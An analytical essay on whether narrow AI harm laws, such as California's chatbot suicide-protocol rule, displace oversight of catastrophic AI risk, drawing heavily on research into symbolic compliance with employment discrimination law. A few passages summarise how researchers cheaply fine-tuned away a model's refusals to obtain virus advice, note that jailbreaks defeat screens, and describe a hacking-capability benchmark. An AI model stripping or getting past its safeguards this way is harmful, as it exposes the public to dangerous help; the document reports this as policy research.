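# Narrow AI harm rules, symbolic compliance and the oversight of catastrophic risk

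## The two kinds of AI rule and the argument that one displaces the other

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in the size of the harm they target. Most AI bills American states considered in 2025 each dealt with one or two distinct harms, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *The new frontier*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Typical subjects are chatbots that talk to teenagers about self-harm, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and hiring software that discriminates. In the same year, California and New York became the first states to pass laws on the worst harms the most powerful AI models might cause.

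People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about how the many laws on narrow AI harms affect the few on catastrophic risk. Some suspect that a company with a good record on the narrow rules comes to look safe, and that the pressure to oversee what its models can do then fades. Others think governments learn how to regulate AI through the narrow rules.

A *narrow harm-specific rule* is a legal duty aimed at one identified kind of harm from AI products. For example, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. *Catastrophic risk oversight* means legal duties and public powers aimed at AI risks, including loss of human control, that could cause mass casualties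 or very large damage. For example, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers (the richest of the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models) to publish how they handle the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage.

The two kinds of rule differ more in the scale of harm they address than in subject matter. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the institute LawAI, sorts AI harms into six categories, and one of them, security threats, could include both a scam that empties a single bank account and an attack that takes down a power grid. Legal scholars also draw a related distinction between regulating AI's uses and regulating AI as a technology. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue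 for regulating the technology, starting at the research stage. Their proposal is broader than catastrophic risk oversight because it also covers harms such as bias, fraud and lost privacy.

The worry that lawmakers focus on immediate risks and neglect large-scale ones predates both California laws. Kolt (2024) reviewed the American and European proposals of the time and found that they mainly addressed immediate risks, leaving gaps on general-purpose systems, the spread of AI to malicious users, and damage to whole institutions. Kolt wrote that lawmakers have a responsibility to address both immediate and large-scale risks.

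The narrow rules respond to real injuries. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* cites OpenAI's figures that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes a wave of lawsuits from families who allege that chatbots contributed substantially to a relative's suicide or to violence against others. A law that gets some of these people to a crisis line is worth having for that reason alone. If it also turns out to weaken another law, that harm should be weighed against the benefit.

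### Safeguards on outputs and limits on capabilities

When a user tells a companion chatbot that they want to die, a system with a working protocol detects the message, withholds anything that would encourage them, and shows a crisis line number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes similar work on a general chatbot. With help from more than 170 mental health experts, the company trained the model to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care, and cut the responses that fell short of its standard by 65–80%. On suicide, the share of answers that followed the rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

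This is an output safeguard, which changes what reaches the user through separate filtering software or (as in OpenAI's case) further training in how to respond. It may well save lives, but it doesn't change the model's ability to write malicious code or explain how to culture a virus.

The Chinese AI company Moonshot took a different kind of step in October 2026, when it removed material that had taught its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to hack. The model is open-weight, which means that the company publishes its trained numerical parameters and anyone can download, run and alter it. Moonshot had noticed that the model grew steadily better at breaking into software during the later stages of training, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material scattered through the general training data and to security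 exercises among the tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, The Next Web).

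That is a modest limit on what the model can do. The company's previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so the trimmed model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was only to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

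The difference matters mostly because output safeguards can be removed. Arbel and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta model to help them obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training that removed the refusals, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues add that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon. A company that keeps its model's weights private can also screen everything that goes in and out, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that easy jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards, defeat those screens too. In their view, a capability already in a model is extremely hard to remove.

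Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better than adding safeguards after training, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical words and phrases from the training text. Their largest filtered model handled medical writing about as well as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on medical exam questions but was not noticeably worse in other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology with both peaceful and military uses, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, while safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone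 supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool.

Moonshot's 9.5 points look small next to those results, probably because hacking overlaps with programming much more than virology overlaps with general knowledge. A model that programs very well will therefore also hack fairly well. Limiting the capabilities that worry people most may mean giving up much of what makes the most powerful models useful.

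Safety testers already treat the model and the product separately. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* covers a comparison of Kimi K3 with American closed models. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to find out what the models could do. A dangerous capability, in this sense, is something a model can do that could contribute to catastrophe, whether or not the public product allows it.

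Narrow rules do not always produce output safeguards, and catastrophic-risk laws do not always produce capability limits. A developer could meet a rule against abusive language by filtering abusive text from its training data, a technique with a long research history. It could also respond to a law about bioweapons only by screening questions about pathogens. Still, a law about what a chatbot shows a distressed teenager gives developers no reason to make the underlying model less capable of cyberattacks.

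### The displacement argument

The suspicion that narrow rules get in the way of larger ones breaks down into four premises:

1. Compliance with narrow rules is largely symbolic, or it leaves dangerous capabilities untouched even when it is real.
2. Legislators, regulators or the public read that compliance as evidence that the developer is safe in general.
3. This reading, or the bargaining around narrow rules, reduces catastrophic risk oversight, so that it arrives weaker, later or not at all.
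4. The oversight lost would have had substance.

Symbolic compliance means meeting a legal duty with policies, offices and procedures that leave the harm or practice largely as it was. OpenAI's figures on suicide-related answers suggest that chatbot compliance is not purely symbolic, which is why the first premise has a second half that is much easier to defend. Even if ChatGPT followed its suicide guidelines 100% of the time, we would learn nothing from that figure about cyberattacks.

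The premise about how people read compliance has some support from privacy law. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, draws on the legal scholar Waldman's account of how regulators increasingly accept the existence of procedures as evidence that a company complies. But in that account, people mistake paperwork about privacy for actual privacy. The displacement argument requires them to take good conduct with vulnerable users as evidence of safety from catastrophe, which is a bigger inference. Someone who accepts privacy paperwork as proof of privacy could still see that a crisis-line notice has nothing to do with bioweapons.

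Narrow AI rules could also displace rules on catastrophic risk through bargaining. A legislature has limited time, and an industry that accepts a child-safety law may ask for something in return, such as a promise to leave frontier models alone. A frontier bill could then fail even if everyone involved understood that the child-safety law does nothing about catastrophe.

If the catastrophic-risk bill would only have produced more paperwork, little oversight was lost when it failed. People who think narrow rules mostly produce paperwork have to explain why a catastrophic-risk law, written by the same legislature for the same companies, would have done better.

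In an early version of the argument, the displacement happens inside the company. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of short cautionary stories. In the first, a safety researcher called Alice is trying to get a new model past a fictional regulator. The model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, which breaks an equity rule. Alice thinks this hardly matters and wants to keep probing the model for capabilities that the standard checks may have missed. Her manager tells her that she will lose her job unless she works only on fixing the recognition problem.

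The story is invented, and is offered as an archetype more than a prediction. It illustrates how compliance work can occupy the people who would otherwise look for dangerous capabilities, an effect that a count of laws would miss. The manager's position is also reasonable, since Alice and a colleague had already spent three months of work between them and found nothing dangerous. The post is awkward support for more oversight of catastrophic risk, because in its next story an agency founded to reduce the risk of extinction approves huge computing runs for the big laboratories and rejects a small group's harmless safety experiment. If such agencies behave that way, losing one might do little harm.

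### Why a hollow rule need not displace anything

Symbolic compliance and displacement are independent problems, so a rule can cause displacement even when compliance is not symbolic. The fix that Alice's manager wants will help the model recognise more faces, which will benefit people with tattoos. The rule achieves its purpose in full, but it still displaces the more important work.

A narrow rule can also fail without displacing anything. A company might post a self-harm protocol on its website and never follow it, which fails the people the rule was meant to protect. But this doesn't displace a frontier bill if no one in state government reads the protocol or is reassured by it, and a separate group of legislators passes the bill on its own schedule.

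So proof of whether companies take chatbot safety seriously or comply only symbolically would not settle whether chatbot laws hold back frontier laws. Stricter enforcement, the obvious remedy for symbolic compliance, could even make displacement worse, because a real success on child safety is more reassuring than a fake one.

### Capacity building and the missing comparison

The rival claim is that narrow rules build the capacity for broader ones. Capacity means staff, expertise, data, legal powers, coalitions and anything else that makes a later, larger rule easier to pass or enforce. The chatbot law that the California Legislature passed offers a small example. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office must publish the data. An office that collects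 such reports learns what developers can measure and how to recognize an evasive answer. That experience may not help with overseeing a frontier model's hacking skills, since a suicide prevention office is an unlikely place to develop expertise in cyberattacks.

Both claims compare the catastrophic risk oversight that a state has at some date, with the narrow rule in place, to the oversight it would have had at that date without the rule, which nobody can observe. Displacement means that the state has less oversight with the rule than it would have had without it, and capacity building means that it has more.

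Moonshot's test shows how much this matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on hacking, while a version with the training data left in scored 90.5%, so removing the data lowered the score. Anyone who compared Kimi K3.1 Pro only with its predecessor, which scored 33.3%, might conclude that the removal had achieved nothing. In the same way, catastrophic risk oversight could grow every year and still be weaker than it would have been without narrow rules, or shrink every year and still be stronger.

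California's record illustrates the difficulty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's catastrophic-risk law and its chatbot law two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025, so displacement was not total, but the catastrophic-risk law might have been stronger without the chatbot bill. It was certainly weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the requirements that were dropped, including yearly audits by independent assessors and a duty to build in a full shutdown capability. It traces the narrowing through the veto and the expert group that followed, without giving chatbots any role. Showing displacement would require some evidence that legislators would have kept the audits if they had not had a chatbot bill to pass.

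Researchers cannot observe what a legislature would have done without a narrow rule, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. They can tell randomly chosen people about a narrow rule and see whether their support for a broader one drops, but survey answers are weak evidence of how legislators would vote. They can also compare states that passed narrow rules early with states that did not. However, states that favor one kind of AI law probably favor the other, which would make narrow rules appear to help broader ones pass even if they had no effect. Records of negotiations sometimes show one provision traded for another, but the provision given up may have had no chance of passing.

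## Legal endogeneity: how employers came to define compliance with civil rights law

The best evidence that companies can satisfy a law with symbolic policies comes from American employment discrimination law. Nearly every American company has an antidiscrimination policy, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. One reason, according to the sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), is that Congress wrote a broad and ambiguous law, managers worked out what obeying it meant in practice, and lawyers and judges gradually accepted the managers' answer, even where the policies did little about discrimination.

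Edelman calls this process *legal endogeneity* because the law's meaning arises inside the organisations that the law regulates. Unlike lobbying, which can shape a statute before it passes, legal endogeneity occurs afterwards and doesn't require anyone to intend it.

### An unclear statute and the people who explained it

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance, as the Talking About Organizations podcast points out in *Organizations and Law*, an episode on Edelman's work. Courts took years to answer questions an employer might have had in the late 1960s, such as whether a written test was lawful if white applicants passed it more often, or whether a foreman could keep promoting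 his friends.

Personnel managers and employment lawyers had answers sooner. They recommended grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices as protection against lawsuits, although Title VII required neither. They also had an interest in making lawsuits sound likely, because worried employers hire more personnel staff and lawyers. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) found that professional journals exaggerated the threat of lawsuits in a related area, wrongful firing.

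Offices and procedures of this kind are *symbolic structures*, which signal attention to a legal duty whether or not they change outcomes. They are symbolic because an outsider can tell that they exist much more easily than whether they work. A symbolic structure can still have real effects, as when a grievance procedure gets a worker her job back.

In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman followed the personnel practices of 52 organisations and used event-history analysis to estimate how quickly those without a practice adopted it as their circumstances changed. She concluded that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, which pushed organisations to give workers more due process, such as formal ways to contest a manager's decision. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a national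 survey of 346 organisations to study how visible symbols of compliance with civil rights law appeared and became standard.

These studies examine adoption, and the date a company opened an equal opportunity office reveals little about whether its managers wanted to prevent discrimination or only to look as though they did. Some probably wanted both, and many may have copied their competitors.

In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) followed one structure, the grievance procedure for discrimination complaints, into the courts. Personnel professionals promoted these procedures as a sensible way to avoid liability, employers adopted them, and judges then adjusted their idea of fair treatment to include them. The researchers call the original advice a "rational myth", meaning a story about what works that people accept because it sounds reasonable. The myth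 came true once courts gave employers credit for having a grievance procedure, because the procedure then did protect them.

### From a rights complaint to a management problem

A discrimination complaint inside a company usually goes to a manager or someone who works for one. Suppose a saleswoman complains that her supervisor gives the best accounts to men. A court would ask whether he did so because of her sex. A personnel officer is more likely to ask how to get the two working together again, and may suggest a meeting or a transfer. If she transfers, she might be happy with her new team, but nobody has decided whether the supervisor discriminated, and he still assigns the accounts.

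Edelman calls this *managerialization*. Managers reshape a legal idea through their own habits of thought until it fits how they run a business. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews the research on how this happens. Managers recast racism and sexism as personality conflicts or failures of communication. They also fold antidiscrimination policy into "diversity", a category broad enough to include diversity of dress style. Some companies appoint equal opportunity officers who have no real authority to change what other managers do.

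A procedure designed to restrain managers can also serve them. Under progressive discipline, a worker gets a spoken warning and then a written one before being fired. This protects employees from a boss's temper, but it also produces a file that a manager can use to justify firing someone for a bad reason.

### How a complaint procedure became a legal defence

In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee's failure to use her bank's grievance procedure did not by itself protect the bank from her harassment claim. The Court added that the bank's argument might have been substantially stronger if the procedure had done more to encourage victims to come forward, which employers' lawyers could read as advice to adopt procedures that did.

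The Court went much further on 26 June 1998, when it decided two more harassment cases. Beth Ann Faragher had worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, where two supervisors repeatedly touched her and made lewd remarks. Kimberly Ellerth had been a saleswoman at Burlington Industries, a textile company, where a manager made advances and hinted that he could make her working life hard, though he never carried out the threats. Ellerth knew the company had a policy against harassment but did not complain under it.

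The justices used the two cases to set one rule. An employer is responsible when a supervisor harasses a subordinate. If the harassment ends in a firing, a demotion or some other concrete job action, the employer has no special defence. If it doesn't, the employer can escape liability by proving two things:

- it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly;
- the worker unreasonably failed to use the opportunities for prevention or correction that the employer provided, or to avoid harm in some other way.

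The Court allowed employers to cite an antiharassment policy with a complaint procedure as evidence of reasonable care, though it did not require every employer to have one. It added that a worker's unreasonable failure to use the procedure would normally be enough to prove the second point. Title VII contains nothing about such procedures. Personnel managers had recommended them as legal protection for years before the Court gave them that effect in 1998.

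The justices did look at the quality of the employer's policy, at least in Faragher's case. Boca Raton had never distributed its harassment policy to the beach staff, and the policy did not assure workers that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when making a complaint. The Court held that the city could not use the defence, and Faragher won.

Lower courts were not always so careful. Krieger and colleagues describe *Leopold v. Baccarat*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2000. Under the company's policy, workers had to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and they had no guarantee against retaliation. The worker who sued testified that she and several coworkers had been too frightened to use the policy, and she pointed out that it departed from federal guidance on effective complaint procedures. The judge acknowledged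 the defects but ruled for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do." An appeals court affirmed the decision.

### What judges did in 1,024 opinions

Researchers can always find a bad decision to cite, so Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, measured how common this reasoning was in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. According to Krieger and colleagues, who used the same sample four years later, the team took every fiftieth opinion from about 51,000 in the legal database Westlaw. They trained law students to record how the judge had treated 45 kinds of organisational structure, from grievance procedures to job descriptions.

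The key measure is *deference*. A judge defers by taking a structure as a sign that the employer did not discriminate, without examining whether the structure is adequate or despite strong evidence that it isn't. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted the hospital's claim that it had dismissed him in a "reduction in force", although he was the only person dismissed.

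In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), by comparison, a woman said that a company had refused to promote her because of her sex. The company cited its rule against employing relatives, because her husband also worked there. She won after the judge read the rule and checked how the company had applied it. Managers had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked at the company and had not mentioned it to her until she complained, and the promotion would not have broken it.

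Deference grew over the period. In the district courts, where cases begin, it appeared in 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. This fits the theory that structures spread among employers first and judges come to accept them later.

Edelman and colleagues also found that judges deferred most when the worker had little clout and when the legal question depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's motive. Judges deferred more often in cases about motive than in cases about a hostile working environment. *Faragher* and *Ellerth* made complaint procedures relevant to harassment, so the opposite would be expected if judges were only following the Supreme Court. They seem instead to have relied on employers' structures when they had little other evidence.

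Krieger and colleagues then examined who won, using logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each recorded feature of a case changes the odds of an outcome when the others are held fixed. Workers won at least a partial victory in 43% of the opinions. Each structure that a judge deferred to had a coefficient of –1.10, meaning it cut the worker's odds of winning anything to about a third of what they would otherwise have been. A worker with a 50% chance would drop to about 25% with one such structure and about 10% with two.

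When a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the coefficient was –1.19. An employer therefore gained nearly as much from a structure the judge never examined as from one the judge approved. When the judge found the structure inadequate, the coefficient was +4.23, which multiplied the worker's odds by almost 70.

Liberal judges generally favoured workers more than conservative judges did, but this advantage unexpectedly shrank when they deferred to employers' compliance structures. The study estimates that deference to one structure cut a worker's odds of winning to about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been before a clearly liberal judge, but only to about half before a clearly conservative one. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by outward signs of due process. The difference between liberal and conservative judges is less certain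 than the main result because it falls just short of statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.

### Did deference decide the cases?

Krieger and colleagues worked from written opinions, and they accept that these can't show whether deference led a judge to rule for the employer. A judge might have decided for other reasons and then mentioned the grievance procedure to make the opinion look better.

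Krieger and colleagues give two arguments against reading all of their results this way. First, the effect didn't shrink when they accounted for judges' politics, as it should have if conservative judges were simply looking for excuses. It also didn't shrink when they compared opinions by the same judge. Second, the effect was just as large (–1.18) in a separate analysis of 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case without a trial, where the worker claimed deliberate unequal treatment. The law forbids judges who rule on such requests to draw inferences against the worker, and Krieger and colleagues think it unlikely that judges would knowingly break this rule to disguise a decision. They conclude that judges often don't notice they are drawing an inference.

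An experiment they cite makes this more plausible. Kaiser and colleagues (2013) gave people descriptions of hypothetical companies. White people and men judged a company with diversity structures to be fairer to minorities and women, even when the description showed that the company had disadvantaged those groups.

However, the regression does not control for the strength of each worker's evidence or the quality of the employer's lawyers. A large company with a proper personnel department may hire better lawyers, and it may also discriminate less. Either would help it win and so make structures look more powerful in court than they are. The one-third figure therefore describes the association between judges' deference and workers' losses well, but it is a poor estimate of how many workers would have won if judges had been more sceptical.

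Krieger and colleagues reply that their theory does not depend on which came first. If judges praise a policy and the employer wins in many cases, other employers will learn that policies protect them, whatever the judges' actual reasons. That is a fair defence of legal endogeneity as an account of how legal standards change, but it doesn't show how much injustice the change caused.

The same inference came up in the Supreme Court in 2011, when women who worked for Wal-Mart tried to sue the company together over pay and promotions that local managers had decided at their discretion. *Policies in Practice*, published in the sociology magazine Contexts, recounts that Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether such discretion could harm a class of women even if the company had a very clear policy of equal treatment. It answers that it could, in circumstances that researchers have found in many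 large organisations. The Court ruled against the women, and the majority opinion cited Wal-Mart's announced policy against sex discrimination as one reason for finding no general policy of discrimination.

### Two duties in one chatbot law

Most laws are somewhat ambiguous, and plenty of them still work. In *Let's Talk* (2019), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation and identifies three conditions that make symbolic compliance likely: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and the presence of legal intermediaries, such as the lawyers and other agents who serve large banks. Edelman's 1992 article also listed weak enforcement as a cause.

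These conditions can serve as a rough test of an AI rule. California's chatbot law, SB 243, has one duty that meets them and one that mostly doesn't.

The law's vague duty is to have a suicide and self-harm protocol. A company has to decide what counts as self-harm content, how much of it its system must catch, and what to do about a teenager writing a sad short story. The crisis referral counts that companies must report are hard to interpret. A high count could mean that the system detects distress well, or that it shows a crisis line to anyone who mentions death. Lawyers and safety consultants have a strong incentive to offer a standard protocol. All three of Krawiec's conditions therefore hold. The theory predicts that companies will settle on similar documents, and that judges will come to treat a document of the usual kind as compliance. Judges will have the chance to do so because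 injured users can sue under the law.

OpenAI's figure for how often ChatGPT's answers on suicide follow the company's rules is much closer to measuring what matters than a count of referrals is. But OpenAI wrote the rules and chose the test. If other companies and then courts adopted its measure, that would also be endogeneity, even if the measure were a good one.

The exact duty applies to users whom the company knows to be minors. During a long conversation, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. An inspector with a test account can check this in an afternoon, and there is little for a consultant to interpret. The main ambiguity is which users the company "knows" to be minors, and a company might prefer not to find out. Apart from that, the theory gives little reason to expect symbolic compliance.

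Yet the vague duty might save a life. The reminder may not do much, because a lonely fifteen-year-old can dismiss it and carry on. Exact rules are easier to enforce because they name an action, but that action may be only loosely connected to the harm. A legislature that wants to avoid symbolic compliance will be tempted to require things that are easy to count.

### When structures work, and who decides which ones count

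Two friendly critics of *Working Law* point to gaps in the book. Albiston (2019), in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, how power affects which symbols become standard, and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. Stryker (2019), in *Political Economy and Working Law*, argues that managerialization usually, though not always, damages workplace equality. Stryker attributes this to market capitalism and liberal ideas of legality, which typically reinforce managerialization and block the reforms that would make judges less deferential.

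Edelman and her coauthors had already conceded that some compliance structures work. Krieger and colleagues cite workplace research in which structures with concrete goals and outside accountability increased the number of women and minorities in management, while many common diversity programmes did little. Their theory is that judges often give credit to good and bad structures alike, which leaves employers with less reason to choose the good ones.

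The court data also suggest that reform is possible. Judges deferred to an average of 0.40 structures per opinion, but they properly examined 0.42, and nearly half of those failed. Krieger and colleagues want judges to give workers a real opportunity to gather evidence on how a policy operates, and they want workers' lawyers to use that opportunity. They advise agencies not to encourage new structures without tangible measures of whether the structures work.

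Krieger and colleagues' advice conflicts with "new governance", a school of legal thought that prefers rewarding organisations for designing their own compliance systems to policing each violation. That approach requires someone who can tell effective systems from symbolic ones, and they doubt that courts can. California's catastrophic-risk law faces the same difficulty because it relies on safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

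The theory has more trouble with power, because explaining the outcome through habits and professional advice can make it seem that nobody was responsible. Employers had obvious reasons to prefer grievance procedures to hiring targets, since grievance procedures leave managers in charge. The court studies also contain some evidence about workers' power. Besides the finding about clout, Krieger and colleagues estimate that, before accounting for how judges treated structures, workers had nearly three times the odds of winning in class actions as in other cases, and about twice the odds when a government agency or public interest firm backed the case. A court would probably defer more to a chatbot company sued by a family alone than to one sued by a state attorney general.

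It is also unclear how much inequality endogeneity can explain. Women might earn less than men even if judges examined every policy carefully, because of who looks after children, for example, or because most people who suffer discrimination never sue. Persistent inequality is therefore weak evidence that antidiscrimination policies are merely symbolic. Edelman presents ambiguous law and its interpretation by managers as one reason for the limited success of these policies, which is a more modest claim than some summaries suggest. Testing it properly requires data on what happened to workers after companies adopted particular structures.

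### One law at a time

Legal endogeneity explains how employers and courts weaken a law in practice, not how one law displaces another. In Edelman's account, a judge sees an employer's efforts against discrimination and wrongly concludes that the employer did not discriminate. Both the efforts and the conclusion concern discrimination, whereas the displacement argument depends on an inference from one subject to another.

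Many of the structures that judges discussed in their opinions had nothing to do with civil rights. Evaluation procedures came up in 29% of the opinions, and personnel offices with no equal opportunity role in 14%. Simple policies against illegal conduct appeared in only 4%. Krieger and colleagues think that judges took such structures as signs of a rational and fair employer, and assumed that such an employer would not discriminate. If judges can treat general orderliness as evidence of a company's conduct on race, then people might treat a good record on child safety as evidence of its conduct on bioweapons, though a personnel office at least has something to do with how a company treats its workers.

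Symbolic compliance also did not stop Congress from legislating on employment. It passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, a new Civil Rights Act in 1991 that let victims of intentional discrimination seek damages before a jury, and the Family and Medical Leave Act in 1993. Judges were becoming more deferential throughout those years. Congress might have acted sooner or more forcefully if companies had had fewer policies to point to. Edelman and her coauthors studied employers, professionals and judges, so their data can't show what legislators would have done.

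## Symbolic and substantive compliance: what workplace and environmental data show

Court opinions show what judges thought of employers' policies, but we need data on outcomes, such as who became a manager, to tell whether the policies helped workers. For environmental rules, the equivalent is data on how much toxic waste left a factory. American law requires many companies to report both, and researchers have used the reports to work out when compliance changes outcomes.

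### Two ways for a policy to fail

Researchers who study organisations use the term *decoupling* for two kinds of failure. In *policy–practice* decoupling, the older idea, a company has a policy but does not follow it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, drew attention to *means–ends* decoupling, in which a company follows its policy faithfully but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

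Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, give a university example of policy decoupled from practice. Academic departments replaced the old-boy network with open job advertisements, but department chairs still ask their friends for leads. A file of advertisements would not show this. A researcher would need to know how the people hired had heard about the jobs, and whether anyone else had a real chance.

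Diversity training is a better example of means–ends decoupling. Among the workplaces Kalev and colleagues studied that trained their managers, 70% made the course compulsory, and 98% used live instructors rather than just a video or website. A researcher could confirm from attendance records that the training took place, but to find out whether it worked, they would need promotion figures from before and after the course, and from similar companies that never held one.

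It would also be means–ends decoupling if a chatbot company showed a crisis line number to every user who mentioned suicide without saving any lives. Research on decoupling can test whether compliance with narrow rules is symbolic, but not whether that compliance leaves dangerous capabilities unchanged.

Companies often choose which policies to adopt, and the resulting *selection effects* are the main difficulty in this research. A company that appoints a diversity manager may already be the kind that promotes women, in which case the manager will look effective even if they do nothing. Selection can also make a policy look worse than it is, for example if heavy polluters join an environmental scheme to protect their reputations.

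### Giving someone the job

Private employers with more than 100 workers must report to the federal government each year how many people of each race and sex they employ in nine broad job categories. Kalev and colleagues obtained these reports for 1971 to 2002 and asked managers at a random sample of the workplaces which of seven diversity programmes their workplace had used, and when. This gave them usable data on 708 workplaces, covering a median of 25 years.

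White men's share of management jobs in the average workplace fell from 81% to 61% over those three decades, so almost any programme adopted late enough would seem to have worked. To avoid this, Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, and removed the changes that all workplaces shared in a given year. They also controlled for factors such as lawsuits, workforce size and the mix of people in junior jobs.

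Three of the programmes make somebody responsible for progress. In an affirmative action plan, a company sets yearly goals for women and minorities and names an officer to pursue them. Some companies hire full-time diversity staff. Others set up a diversity committee of people from different departments, who look for problems and check whether things are improving. The other four are aimed at individuals. Training and diversity evaluations, which grade managers on their record, are supposed to reduce managers' bias. Networking and mentoring are supposed to give women and minorities the contacts that white men already have.

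The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme, holding the other programmes fixed. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. "None" means no statistically significant change.

| Programme | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
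| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | none | +4% |
| Mentoring | 11% | none | +24% | none |
| Networking | 19% | +8% | none | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations | 19% | +6% | none | −8% |
| Diversity training | 39% | none | −7% | none |

Diversity training was the most popular programme that the government did not require, and it helped none of the three groups. *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) reports that its popularity kept growing and that 65% of large firms offered it by 2005, partly because corporate lawyers advised them to. Yet the paper also reports that hundreds of studies going back to the 1930s suggest that antibias training doesn't reduce bias or change behaviour.

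Diversity committees did best, even though they can look symbolic because a committee costs little and needs no new staff. Kalev and colleagues think committees work because they make specific people responsible for a goal that, when left to everyone, tends to lose out to production quotas and financial targets. Having someone responsible also made some of the other programmes more effective. Training helped white women more, and mentoring helped black women more, in workplaces that also had a diversity plan, committee or staff.

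The gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women rose from 23% to about 26% of managers, and black women from 1.4% to 1.8%. The federal reports put nearly all managers in one category, so the data can't show whether anyone reached executive positions.

Selection is less of a problem here than in most such research, because comparing a workplace with itself over time removes any lasting difference between fair-minded companies and the rest. It doesn't remove the effect of a change in a company's attitude. If a new chief executive sets up a committee and also starts telling department heads to promote more women, the committee's estimated effect would include the effect of those instructions.

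Kalev and colleagues tested whether an earlier event might have caused both the programme and the promotions by adding markers for the two or three years before each adoption. The results barely changed. They were also similar when the analysis included only workplaces that adopted a given programme at some point. Early adopters, who were presumably the keenest, benefited no more from the programmes than late adopters.

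The gains could still be due to a chief executive who set up a committee and made other changes in the same year. But a keen new boss might just as easily order training, and training shows no such gains. Selection could explain the whole pattern only if serious bosses chose committees and half-hearted ones chose training. That is possible, but it seems less likely than the simpler explanation that committees do some good.

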